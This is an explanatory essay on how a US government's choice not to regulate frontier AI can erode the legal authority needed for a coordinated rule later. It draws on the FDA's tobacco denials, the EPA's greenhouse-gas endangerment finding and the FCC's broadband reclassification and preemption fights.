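# How declining to regulate AI now can remove the legal means to coordinate later

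## What it means to lose the legal power to coordinate

Regulatory restraint is a government's choice not to impose binding requirements on an industry. Governments face this choice with every new technology, and now with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. People who favour restraint often add that it is easy to reverse, because the government can regulate later if the technology turns out to be dangerous. Whether it can depends partly on politics and partly on which officials have a legal basis for acting in an emergency, meaning a statute, rule, order or contract that entitles a government body to require something of a company.

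An AI emergency may require every developer to do the same thing at the same time. A company that holds back a model while its rivals continue loses ground, so it may agree to hold back only if its rivals must too. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) note in *The Next Mythos Moments* that leading AI companies have themselves suggested a coordinated slowdown, while conceding that none of them could bring one about alone. A government could do so with a uniform rule, meaning one requirement that binds every developer of comparable systems nationwide.

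The worry is that if a government declines to regulate AI now, it may later find that nobody in office can lawfully impose a coordinating rule, and that restoring the power would take longer than the danger allows. This could happen even if the original restraint was wise and the power could eventually be restored. The risk depends on how the government holds back, because some ways of declining to regulate leave the legal authority in place and others remove it.

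### Where the power to regulate comes from

In the United States, the legal power to coordinate starts with Congress. A federal agency has only delegated authority, which is power that Congress has given it by statute. The agency uses that authority to make rules that set specific requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes these rules as the means of implementing statutes. Courts give a rule the force of law only if Congress delegated the power to make it.

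Agencies usually issue rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposal, invites public comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final rule, which generally takes effect at least 30 days later (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021, *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*). If the agency has "good cause" to skip the comments, for instance because waiting would be impracticable, it can issue an interim final rule and take comments after the rule is in force. This exception lets an agency use its existing authority faster but does not give it new authority.

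Presidents can act more quickly, through executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2014), an order's requirements can have the force of law only if they rest on power that comes from the Constitution or that Congress has delegated. In the leading case, *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court overturned President Truman's wartime seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that the president's power to issue an order must stem from one of those two sources, according to the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President’s Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*. So a president who wants to impose a requirement on every AI developer usually needs an existing statute that allows it.

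To make a rule uniform, the federal government needs power over state law as well as over companies. States can pass their own laws without asking Congress, and if those laws differ, adding a federal rule doesn't make the rules uniform. The federal government therefore needs preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. This power follows from the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Stepping In* (2025) distinguishes three forms. Congress can state explicitly which state laws it displaces. Federal law also overrides a state law that conflicts with it, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. And federal law can regulate a field so completely that it leaves no room for state law.

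Agency rules can preempt state law just as statutes can, but an agency can do this only within its delegated authority. The two powers therefore tend to disappear together. A federal appeals court made the point in 2019 about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency for telephone, broadcasting and cable: where the FCC lacks authority to regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law." An agency that announces that some industry is none of its business may thus find that it has handed the industry to the states. (Congress can grant the power to preempt separately, though the judges in that case disagreed about whether it has to do so expressly.)

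Congress, however, can bar state rules without putting a federal rule in their place. This is called deregulatory preemption, and it leaves neither level of government with a legal basis for acting. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that when Congress has preempted state laws on new technologies, it has mostly wanted to stop conflicting state laws from fragmenting a national industry, to keep outlier states from setting the rules for everyone, or to draw on federal expertise, especially in national security. Barring state rules without replacing them can achieve the first two aims, but federal expertise is of little use without some federal power to apply it.

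### Four ways of holding back

A government can leave a power unused, with the agency writing no rule under the statute that grants it. It can disclaim the power by formally stating that the power does not exist or that it will not use it, as the Food and Drug Administration did for decades with tobacco. It can revoke the order or rule through which it was using the power. Or it can bar the use of the power by statute. In all four cases companies face no federal requirement, but the cases differ in what the government must do to regulate later.

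| Form of restraint | Who can reverse it | By what procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a power unused | The agency or president who holds the power | A rule after notice and comment, or an interim final rule for good cause; an order, if the power is the president's |
| Disclaiming a power | The agency or president concerned, or a successor | A new reading of the statute, with reasons for the change, and usually a new rule; courts then decide whether the power exists |
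| Revoking an executive order | Any later president | A new order, which can take a day |
| Revoking a rule | The agency | Notice and comment again, with reasons; a new statute if Congress itself struck the rule down |
| Barring the power by statute | Congress | A new statute that the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto |

Executive orders are as easy to restore as they are to revoke. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces sixteen years of reversals in the policy on notices about union rights that federal contractors must post. Clinton reversed his predecessor's policy in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's in February 2001, and Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009, each needing only a signature to do so.

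Rules take longer to repeal and to restore, since both generally require the same procedure as issuing them. Bowers and Sheffner explain that an agency changing course must show that the new policy fits the statute and has good reasons behind it. It must also address earlier factual findings that contradict the new policy and consider "serious reliance interests" that the change would upset. That last requirement protects those who have adapted to the current situation, and after a period of restraint they are the companies that built their products while no rule applied.

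Congress can also make a revocation last. If it strikes down a rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, the agency may not reissue a "substantially similar" rule without new legislation, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Legislative Branch* explains. Congress can instead leave the authority in law but bar the agency from spending money to use it.

### Why courts now make it harder to go back

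Until 2024, the courts made it easier for an agency to change its mind about its own powers. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, a judge who found a statute silent or ambiguous had to accept any permissible reading that the responsible agency offered, even if the agency had read the same words the opposite way a few years earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* describes the presumption behind the doctrine, which was that ambiguity implicitly gave the agency authority to interpret the law. An agency could therefore disclaim a power with fairly little risk of losing it. One administration could decide that a vague statute did not cover some product, the next could decide that it did, and both could win in court.

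The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that arrangement. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, treating it as having a single best meaning that was fixed when Congress enacted it. They may still consult the agency's view, which they find especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time of enactment and has kept to it since. If an agency denies for twenty years that it has a power and then claims that power in a crisis, its opponents can cite the earlier denials as evidence against it.

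The same decision can also work against a government that wants to do less. If the best reading of a statute gives an agency a power, the agency cannot remove that power by disclaiming it. ASAE's *For Associations, the New Era of Administrative Law Brings Opportunities and Risks* (2026) gives the example of a federal court in Maryland that used *Loper Bright* to rule against a Trump administration regulation on health insurance marketplaces, because the statute likely required more protection than the administration was offering. The Court also left express delegations alone, so Congress can still tell an agency to define a term, or to regulate as it finds "appropriate", and judges will respect the grant. The decision mainly makes it harder for officials to apply old or vague statutes to something new, such as AI. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, listed AI among the fields in which courts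 would now play a commanding role, asking, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?"

Under the major questions doctrine, judges also look for clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic or political significance. On this reasoning the Supreme Court stopped the workplace safety agency from imposing a vaccine mandate on 84 million people, and stopped the Department of Education from cancelling $430 billion of student loans. A rule that halted the release of frontier models across the country might well count as a major question.

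The latest case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets a president "regulate" importation after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The Court held, six to three, that this power did not include tariffs. No earlier president had found such a power in the act, and all six Justices in the majority joined a passage calling this "strong evidence that it does not exist." The Court thus counted past restraint against the government, even though leaving a power unused looks like the mildest of the four forms.

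How far that reasoning extends is debatable. The act was almost fifty years old, and presidents had regularly used it for other purposes while imposing tariffs under other statutes, so their not using it for tariffs was evidence of what it allowed. The fact that no agency had applied its powers to frontier models before any existed would be much weaker evidence.

The government had also argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes. Chief Justice Roberts rejected this, saying that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Kagan and two colleagues also ruled against the tariffs, but by ordinary reading of the statute, and the three dissenters would have upheld them. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the administrative law professor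 Ronald Levin points out that Barrett now treats the doctrine as little more than ordinary interpretation, and he expects it to matter less than it once seemed to. So the inference from non-use, which six justices supported, is the firmer of the two obstacles. Still, a president who invokes a broadly worded emergency law in an AI crisis would be unwise to expect judges to read it more generously because of the crisis.

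### The case that restraint forbids nothing

Those who think declining to regulate does no lasting harm have a strong constitutional argument, because a legislature doesn't lose its power by not using it. No Congress can bind a later one. Even after delegating authority, Congress "retains its general legislative power", according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, and it can amend what an agency may do. The *Loper Bright* majority likewise wrote that if people dislike a court's reading of a statute, the political branches are "always free to act by revising the statute." In an opinion piece for *The Washington Times*, Erwin (2024) applied the argument to AI, urging Congress to block state AI laws and maintaining that it could still pass its own rules later, as the need arose.

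The tariff case gives this side some help as well. Before 2025 no Supreme Court ruling settled whether the emergency act covered tariffs, and a president who held back would have left the question open for a successor. Trump used the power, and the Court closed the question for every president after him. Overreach can destroy a legal basis faster than neglect does. Moreover, the government collected more than $200 billion before it lost, so a doubtful legal basis is not the same as having no power at all. (It now has to run a refund programme, and companies facing a rule they expect to defeat in court have less reason to comply in the meantime.)

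The usual reply is that Congress's power helps little if Congress seldom uses it. Weinberg points out in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that Congress has not passed a general privacy law since the internet began. Leicht and Phillips-Robins grant that restraint can be the best response to a new technology. But they judged in July 2026 that a major AI bill was unlikely to pass that year, and they expect officials who have prepared no tools to end up either cracking down under "contested legal authority" or having no options. They had a recent example in the abrupt restrictions that the administration placed on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI that June.

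Both claims can be true, since one concerns what Congress may do and the other what officials can do until Congress acts. In practice, the two sides disagree about how long that interval lasts and how much harm happens during it, which nobody can work out from the Constitution. Past cases give some evidence if we ask the same questions of each: what exactly the government gave up, who could restore it, how long restoring it took, and what happened when someone wanted to use the power while it was gone.

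## Tobacco and greenhouse gases: agencies that denied their own authority

When an agency says it lacks a power, the statute doesn't change, so someone can later ask a court whether the agency was right. The Supreme Court reached opposite answers in two well-known cases. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) denied for decades that it could regulate tobacco, then claimed that it could, and the Court ruled that it could not. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) denied that it could regulate greenhouse gases and defended that position before the Court, which ruled that it could.

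### Eighty years of denials about tobacco

The FDA enforces the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which defines a drug to include any product other than food that its maker intends to affect the structure or function of the body. It defines medical devices similarly. Nicotine calms, stimulates and suppresses appetite by acting on the brain, so on a literal reading a cigarette looks like a device for delivering a drug.

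Federal officials had taken the opposite view since before the act existed. In 1914 the FDA's predecessor announced that it had no authority over tobacco unless the seller made therapeutic claims for it. According to the opinions in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), on FindLaw, officials repeated this in letters, testimony and court briefs through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. When the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health petitioned the FDA to regulate cigarettes in 1977, the commissioner refused. The group sued, and the agency's lawyers argued that Congress had long known of the FDA's view and had "acquiesced" in it. The appeals court sided with the agency in 1980 and said that any expansion of the statute was "the job of Congress."

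In August 1995 the FDA reversed itself and proposed a rule to keep tobacco away from children. The proposal drew more than 700,000 comments, a record for the agency. The final rule, issued in August 1996, banned sales to anyone under 18, required retailers to check younger buyers' photo identification, and restricted vending machines and advertising, according to LSU Law's *Reading a case closely*, an annotated copy of the ruling. The FDA had found that 82 percent of adult smokers had their first cigarette before 18 and that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. Tobacco companies sued. A trial judge accepted that the FDA had jurisdiction but put most of the rule on hold during the appeal. The appeals court rejected the FDA's claim of jurisdiction in 1998, and the Supreme Court did the same in March 2000 by five votes to four.

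### How the denials became evidence

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, was willing to assume that cigarettes might fit the definition of a drug or device. Her first argument was that they did not fit the rest of the act. The FDA may leave a product on the market only if it is safe for its intended use, and the FDA had concluded that cigarettes were unsafe. If the act covered them, she reasoned, the agency would have to ban them. Congress clearly did not want a ban, because since 1965 it had passed laws on warnings and advertising that were written on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale.

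Justice O'Connor then reviewed the denials that the FDA had authority over tobacco. After the Surgeon General linked smoking to disease in 1964, members of Congress asked what the existing agencies could do, and health officials testified that the FDA had no jurisdiction. Congress considered several bills that would have given the FDA jurisdiction but passed none of them. In 1965 it instead enacted a labelling law that required one warning on cigarette packs and barred anyone from requiring any other. Congress passed five more tobacco statutes by 1992, while officials kept testifying that the FDA had no role. In 1972, the FDA commissioner testified that cigarette regulation was "to be the domain of Congress."

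O'Connor inferred that Congress had relied on the FDA's statements about the limits of its power when it built a separate scheme, and had thereby "effectively ratified" them. The Court then read the older statute in light of the newer ones. O'Connor said her conclusion rested on Congress having acted on the FDA's denials, not on the FDA's change of mind or on the bills that Congress had rejected.

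Finally, she doubted that Congress would have handed over a decision of such economic and political importance "in so cryptic a fashion". This reasoning later contributed to the major questions doctrine. The majority nonetheless accepted that tobacco was "perhaps the single most significant threat to public health in the United States."

### The dissent, and what the denials really cost

Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the four dissenters. He thought the statute's text plainly covered nicotine, and he cited its history, in which the FDA's chief told senators in 1934 that the proposed definition was "all-inclusive." He argued that none of the later tobacco laws took jurisdiction away from the FDA, and that they were just as consistent with Congress wanting to leave the question open. After 1995, Congress had also rejected bills to strip the FDA of authority, and in 1997 it enacted a clause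 stating that its new FDA law did not affect the question.

Breyer also read the denials more narrowly. He thought officials had mostly been saying that they could not prove manufacturers *intended* cigarettes to act as a drug. Then, in the early 1990s, the FDA obtained internal industry documents, including one from 1972 in which a tobacco company scientist urged executives to think of the cigarette as a dispenser of nicotine doses. He suggested that an agency that says it cannot regulate a substance unless people eat it should be free to act once it learns that they do.

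O'Connor replied that the denials had been "essentially unconditional." The record partly supports each of them. Officials in 1963 and 1977 pointed to the absence of health claims, a gap that new evidence might fill. Officials in 1972 and 1983 told Congress that the subject was for Congress to decide, and no document from a tobacco company could change that. An agency that wants to hold back without giving up its power would do better to cite missing evidence.

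It is less clear that the FDA would have kept the power to regulate tobacco if it had never denied having it. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, ordered health warnings on cigarettes in 1964, and Congress overrode it with the weaker 1965 law. In 1975 a court found that the Consumer Product Safety Commission could regulate cigarettes under a law on hazardous substances, and Congress took that power away the next year, before the commission could use it. Congress might well have stopped the FDA too if it had acted in 1965. But when the FDA did act, more than three years passed without Congress stopping it, as Breyer pointed out. By the 1990s, then, the main obstacle was the legal record left by earlier officials and Congresses.

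Only new legislation could overcome the Supreme Court's ruling. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. That was nine years after the ruling and thirteen after the FDA's rule. The FDA's estimate of annual deaths implies that tobacco killed more than 3.5 million Americans in those nine years. The rule would have prevented few of these deaths, because it aimed to keep children from smoking, and they would have fallen ill decades later. The delay mostly harmed people who started smoking during it.

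### Greenhouse gases: a denial the Court refused to accept

Under section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act, the EPA "shall" set standards for "any air pollutant" from new vehicles if its administrator judges that the pollutant contributes to air pollution that may reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. Once the agency makes this judgment, called an endangerment finding, it has to regulate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* explains.

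The EPA's first formal position was that it could regulate carbon dioxide. Its general counsel reached that conclusion in 1998, while acknowledging that the agency had not chosen to do so, and his successor repeated the opinion to a congressional committee in 1999. Two weeks later, nineteen private organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency, by then under a new administration, refused in September 2003. Relying on the tobacco ruling, it argued that climate change also had a "political history" and that Congress, which had declined to set binding emission limits in 1990, would have said so explicitly if it had wanted the EPA to act. The agency added that even if it had the power, it would be unwise to use it yet.

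States, cities and environmental groups challenged the refusal in court. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a five-justice majority that the statute was "unambiguous" and that its definition of "air pollutant" covered greenhouse gases. He gave two reasons why the tobacco case did not help the agency. First, the FDA would have had to ban cigarettes if it had jurisdiction over them, while the EPA would only set emission standards, and would have to allow time to develop the technology and consider its cost. Second, Congress had passed no law that conflicted with regulating greenhouse gases, and it could not have relied on the EPA's denials of authority because the agency had made none before 2003.

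Stevens also rejected the EPA's fallback argument. The agency had cited voluntary programmes and the president's negotiations with developing countries, which he called a "laundry list of reasons not to regulate" that had nothing to do with whether the gases endangered anyone. The EPA could decline to act only if it found that the gases did not contribute to climate change, or gave a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not decide whether they did. The Court required the EPA to base its reasons on the statute, but did not order it to make an endangerment finding.

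The denial lasted about three and a half years and ended without action by Congress or a new president. The challengers could end it because the word "shall" created a duty they could ask a court to enforce, and because the Court let them sue. Chief Justice John Roberts and three colleagues would have dismissed the case because, in their view, Massachusetts could not trace its lost coastline to missing car standards. With one more vote for that view, the denial would have stood until the EPA chose to withdraw it.

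The agency made its endangerment finding in 2009, a decade after the petition. It issued the first vehicle standards in 2010 and later revised them many times, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026).

### The EPA denies the power again

In August 2025 the EPA proposed to return to its 2003 position, arguing in *Reconsideration of 2009 Endangerment Finding and Greenhouse Gas Vehicle Standards* (2025) that section 202(a) does not authorise emission standards "to address global climate change concerns." It finalised the change on 12 February 2026, rescinding the 2009 finding and repealing every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles and engines. The summary of EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* describes the purpose as implementing the "best reading" of the statute, the test from *Loper Bright*. According to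 Taft's *EPA Withdraws Endangerment Finding, Rescinds Vehicle GHG Emission Standards*, the agency also argued that vehicle standards are futile because eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would barely change global temperature.

Health and environmental groups sued in the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 February, the day the EPA published the rule. Massachusetts and 21 other states followed in March, along with New York City, Los Angeles and other cities (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. EPA*). The case has moved slowly. In April the judges put off setting a schedule for the main briefs until they had dealt with preliminary motions (Menton 2026, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*). In late July many of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause so that the EPA could redo its futility analysis, which they said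 it had changed between the proposal and the final rule.

The rule took effect on 20 April, so carmakers now face no federal greenhouse gas standard while the courts decide whether the EPA had the authority to remove it. In September the agency also repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants, which raises separate legal questions. Neither dispute had reached a final decision by early December, according to Johansson's *GHG Standards Repeal* (2026).

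### What separated the two cases

The two cases differed more in the consequences of accepting the agency's jurisdiction than in the breadth of the text. Breyer's literal reading of the drug definition was about as strong as Stevens's reading of "any air pollutant", and O'Connor did not seriously contest it. But she thought that accepting the FDA's jurisdiction would lead to a ban that nobody wanted. Accepting the EPA's jurisdiction led to ordinary standards with time to comply.

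The length of each agency's denial seems to have mattered less than what Congress did in the meantime. Congress had rejected bills to require or authorise regulation in both cases, and neither majority treated those failed bills as decisive. But Congress had enacted six tobacco laws after hearing that the FDA had no authority, and no comparable climate laws. The length of the denial mattered mainly because it gave Congress time to pass such laws. The tobacco ruling came 35 years after the first of them, while the EPA's denial was under four years old when the Court rejected it.

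The votes are a reason for caution about these distinctions. Six of the seven justices who heard both cases took the same side each time, for or against the agency's power, and the difference between the two records may not have mattered much to them. The four dissenters in the tobacco case all joined the majority in the climate case, and Justice Anthony Kennedy was the only justice in both majorities.

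Still, the pattern is a useful warning for an agency that disclaims power over AI. The disclaimer alone probably does limited damage, but the damage grows if Congress then writes AI laws that assume it is correct, especially laws that keep agencies out.

### How lawyers would argue them after *Loper Bright*

Tobacco companies would have an easier case today. O'Connor declined to hold the FDA's reversal against it, but judges now give most weight to a reading that an agency adopted early and kept. The FDA's denial of authority over tobacco, first made in 1914 and maintained for eighty years, closely fits that description. The FDA would have one better argument than it had in 2000. O'Connor relied partly on the idea that later statutes can "shape or focus" earlier ones, but if a statute's meaning is fixed at enactment, laws passed after 1965 should not be able to narrow an act of 1938. The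 agency could then rely on the 1934 testimony that the definition was all-inclusive. It would probably still lose under the major questions doctrine.

For greenhouse gases, neither side can appeal to steady practice. The EPA claimed the power in 1998, denied it in 2003, used it from 2009 and denied it again in 2026, so its latest reading deserves little weight on grounds of consistency. The challengers also have a Supreme Court holding on the same statutory words, which the appeals court must follow. The EPA's hope is to win at the Supreme Court. Its 2003 argument, that a matter so important needed explicit words from Congress, failed there in 2007 but resembles the major questions doctrine the Court has since adopted. All five justices of the 2007 majority have left, and the law firm Davis Polk expects the case to reach the Supreme Court.

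If the EPA wins, how long the restraint lasts will depend on the Supreme Court's reasoning. If the justices accept only the futility argument, a later administration could gather new evidence and make a new finding. If they hold that the statute's best reading excludes climate standards, no later administration could use section 202(a) to set them, and only Congress could restore the power. Menton, a critic of the 2009 finding, suspects the appeals court of moving slowly so that a new president can reverse the rescission in 2029 before the Supreme Court rules. Whatever the judges' motives, the timing matters because a later administration can undo the 2026 disclaimer with another rule until the Supreme Court rules.

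## Broadband: the FCC gives up authority over internet service

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave up power in a different way from the FDA and the EPA. Its powers over a service depend on the service's legal category, and for two decades the courts let the agency choose the category for broadband internet. One category gave it extensive control over internet providers, and the other gave it almost none. Successive majorities on the commission kept switching between the two until January 2025, when a court ruled that the law allowed only the category that gave the agency less power.

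### Telecommunications service or information service

Congress created the two categories in 1996, when it amended the Communications Act of 1934. A telecommunications service, such as the telephone, carries whatever the customer sends, between points the customer chooses, without changing it. Title II of the act makes companies that sell these services common carriers, a status modelled on the law of railways and public utilities. Common carriers must charge just and reasonable prices and may not discriminate unjustly between customers, and the FCC can write detailed rules to enforce these duties.

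An information service lets customers store, process, retrieve or otherwise handle information. It comes under Title I, and the FCC may not treat its provider as a common carrier. The agency has only "ancillary" authority over such services, which allows it to do what it reasonably must to carry out another duty that Congress has given it.

Internet access has features of both a telecommunications service and an information service. A provider carries data between a home and a website much as a telephone company carries a call. But it also runs computers that translate web addresses into numerical ones and store copies of popular pages nearby so that they load faster. For twenty-five years lawyers argued over whether this processing made the whole product an information service.

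They cared mostly because of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike instead of blocking, slowing or favouring some of it. Such a rule effectively treats providers as common carriers, so the FCC needed Title II to impose one.

In 1998 the FCC classified high-speed transmission over telephone lines as a telecommunications service, separate from internet access, which customers then usually bought from another company. Cable companies sold transmission and access together, and in 2002 the FCC decided that the combination was purely an information service. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Brand X* (2005). Justice Clarence Thomas found the word "offering" in the statute ambiguous, since a cable company might be offering only the finished product or also the transmission inside it. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, the FCC could choose either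 reading. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, compared the FCC's position to a pizzeria claiming that it doesn't offer delivery but will bring the pizza to your house. By 2007 the FCC had also classified broadband over telephone lines, power lines and wireless networks as information services.

The agency still wanted some influence over how providers behaved, so in 2005 it adopted net neutrality principles as voluntary guidelines. In 2008 it tried to enforce them against Comcast, according to Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down*. Comcast had been slowing file-sharing traffic. In *Comcast* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the FCC's order because the agency could not tie it to any duty in the act. The FCC then issued formal rules, still relying on its lesser powers, and in 2014 the same court struck down the bans on blocking and discrimination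 because they treated providers as common carriers.

A majority of commissioners could have regained the missing power at any time by reclassifying broadband. In 2015 a majority did so and adopted net neutrality rules, which the D.C. Circuit upheld. After a change of administration, the FCC's 2018 order returned broadband to Title I and repealed the rules, keeping only a requirement that providers disclose how they manage traffic. The D.C. Circuit upheld that decision too, in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). Under *Chevron*, the same court had approved opposite readings of the same words three years apart. Two of the three judges in *Mozilla* doubted that the 2018 reading still described what customers were buying, but they thought *Brand X* bound them.

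### The FCC tries to keep the states out

The FCC wanted internet service to be free of net neutrality rules nationwide, but it expected some states to write their own. Its 2018 order therefore included a "Preemption Directive" barring states from imposing any requirement that the FCC had "repealed or decided to refrain from imposing", or any stricter one.

The FCC had some reason to think it could still block state rules. In 2004 it had declared an early internet calling service to be an information service and announced that state utility rules would conflict with its "policy of nonregulation". Spiwak's *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services* defends this strategy and traces its success in the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, which in 2007 and again in 2018 blocked Minnesota from regulating internet calls. The later ruling held that any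 state regulation of an information service conflicts with the federal policy. The FCC also argued that a provider could not apply California's rules only to Californian traffic, because a single web page may draw on servers in several states.

In *Mozilla*, the D.C. Circuit upheld the reclassification but rejected the directive that accompanied it (opinion excerpted in Benjamin and Speta 2020, *Internet and Telecommunication Regulation*). An agency can preempt only within its delegated authority, so the judges looked for a power that could support the directive. The FCC had express authority over common carriers, radio and cable television, but it had just declared that broadband providers were not common carriers, and broadband was neither radio nor cable television. The FCC could not use its ancillary authority either, because it could not name an express duty that this authority would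 serve.

The argument about inseparable traffic failed for the same reason. According to Spiwak's summary of the ruling, the judges held that inseparability helps settle where federal authority ends and state authority begins only if the federal government has authority to start with. They left open the possibility that a particular state law might conflict with federal law. Judge Stephen Williams dissented on this point because he thought the power to choose lighter regulation had to include the power to protect it from the states.

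Two other appeals courts soon applied the reasoning to actual state laws. A 2018 California statute essentially copied the repealed federal rules for customers in the state, and industry associations asked the courts to block it. The Ninth Circuit refused in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), relying on a contrast between two Supreme Court cases.

Congress had authorised the transportation secretary to limit the size of oil tankers in Puget Sound, and the secretary decided not to ban large ones. In *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978), the Supreme Court held that Washington State could not ban them either. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Court refused to let the FCC override state accounting rules for local telephone service, an area where Congress had denied it power. The Ninth Circuit judges thought broadband was like the Louisiana case, because the FCC had "surrendered"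 its authority. The FCC itself had said in its 2018 order that it could find no source of authority for net neutrality rules once broadband was classified as an information service.

An agency that has the power to regulate an industry but chooses not to use it can sometimes stop states from regulating that industry too, while an agency that disclaims the power usually cannot. Disclaiming the power can therefore make it harder for a government to keep an industry unregulated nationwide.

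New York's case went further, because the state regulated prices, which the 2015 rules had deliberately left alone. A 2021 law required providers to offer low-income households broadband for no more than $15 a month, or $20 for a faster connection. A trial judge blocked the law, but a divided Second Circuit panel reversed him in *New York State Telecommunications Association, Inc. v. James* (2024). The providers argued that Congress had reserved price regulation of interstate communications for the federal government. The majority pointed out that at least ten states regulated cable television prices when cable, too, was a lightly regulated Title I service. It accepted that Congress can leave an industry with neither federal nor state regulation, but found that Congress had not done so here and could not do so "subtly".

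The judges also had little sympathy for the companies, several of which had lobbied for Title I so that the FCC would have no authority over them and were now asking the court to rescue them from "their own strategic decisions."

The three rulings conflict with the Eighth Circuit's decisions on internet calls, so they didn't settle the question for every industry. But when the Supreme Court declined to review the second Eighth Circuit decision in 2019, Justices Thomas and Gorsuch wrote separately that they doubted a federal policy, "let alone a policy of nonregulation", counts as law that can override a state's. The three rulings would be an obstacle if the FCC tried to preempt state AI laws, an option it began to explore in 2025.

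### How the FCC could have regulated lightly and kept its power

The FCC does not have to use every power Title II grants it. Under a 1996 provision on "forbearance", the agency can decline to apply parts of the act that it finds unnecessary. Its 2015 order did not apply price regulation and many other requirements, and according to the government, its 2024 order did not apply "the bulk" of Title II.

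Forbearance also binds the states. The act says that a state commission may not go on enforcing a provision that the FCC has decided not to apply. The Second Circuit read this to mean that once the FCC lifts an obligation from a Title II service, states cannot impose the same obligation, and it found no equivalent in Title I. Had the FCC left broadband in Title II and forborne from regulating prices, New York's price cap would have been in serious trouble. (The state could have replied that the text mentions only state commissions, and that its legislature had written a new law.)

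By keeping broadband under Title II and forbearing from most of its rules, the FCC could have had nearly everything it wanted in 2018, with few federal requirements and the authority to block stricter state rules and to act if something went wrong. The FCC argued that it would be "incongruous" if forbearance displaced state rules but a finding that no federal rule applied did not displace them. The D.C. Circuit answered that the agency could not disown Title II while "still clinging to" the powers that came with it.

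The companies' lobbying suggests why deregulators nevertheless preferred Title I. Under Title II, a later commission can withdraw forbearance and regulate, but under Title I it must first reclassify broadband and defend that decision in court. The deregulators wanted restraint that would be hard to reverse, and they accepted the loss of preemption, though they may not have expected it.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Upholds FCC Deregulation of Broadband Service* (2019), the agency had failed to appreciate the full implications of its decision. The *Mozilla* judges identified three such implications besides preemption. The law that regulates access to utility poles, where providers hang their cables, covers telecommunications services but not information services. Lifeline, a programme that subsidises connections for poor households, can by law pay only common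 carriers. And the FCC had not considered public safety at all, although Congress lists it among the agency's purposes. The court let the reclassification stand but ordered the FCC to address all three. In October 2020 the commission did so and kept its 2018 order unchanged.

### Two emergencies without Title II

The public safety question had become concrete in mid-2018, a few months after the FCC adopted its order, when Verizon slowed the mobile data of Santa Clara County firefighters while they fought a large wildfire in California. The fire chief said in a court filing that speeds fell to about one two-hundredth of normal, and that Verizon's staff told his department to buy a more expensive plan. Verizon called the incident a customer service mistake.

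When the county raised the incident in *Mozilla*, the FCC's lawyers argued that it showed that the light approach was working, since public anger had led Verizon to create a new plan for emergency services. According to Benjamin and Speta, the judges refused to consider either side's account because the events came after the order. But they accepted the county's broader point that blocking or slowing traffic in an emergency can do irreparable harm, because "people could be injured or die."

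The incident is weaker evidence against the repeal than it first appears. The 2015 rules barred providers from slowing particular content or applications, while Verizon had slowed all of the department's traffic once the department used up its monthly allowance. The FCC might have found this unreasonable under a more general standard in the rules, but they did not plainly forbid it. The repeal did clearly deprive the county of a federal agency that could hear its complaint and order a remedy.

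The pandemic was a broader test. On 13 March 2020, the day President Trump declared a national emergency, FCC chairman Ajit Pai asked internet and telephone companies to sign the Keep Americans Connected pledge. Companies that signed promised that for 60 days they would not cut off households and small businesses that could not pay because of the pandemic, would waive those customers' late fees, and would open their Wi-Fi hotspots to anyone who needed them. Pai later extended the pledge to the end of June. Around 800 companies and trade associations signed it, including the largest providers.

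This was an impressive quick response, and few agencies could have written a binding rule for so many companies in a day. But the FCC could not make the promises binding on broadband providers. It could not require a company to sign, order a signatory to reconnect a family, or keep the protection going once the companies wanted it to end. The agency had already learned from *Comcast* that it could not turn voluntary principles into orders.

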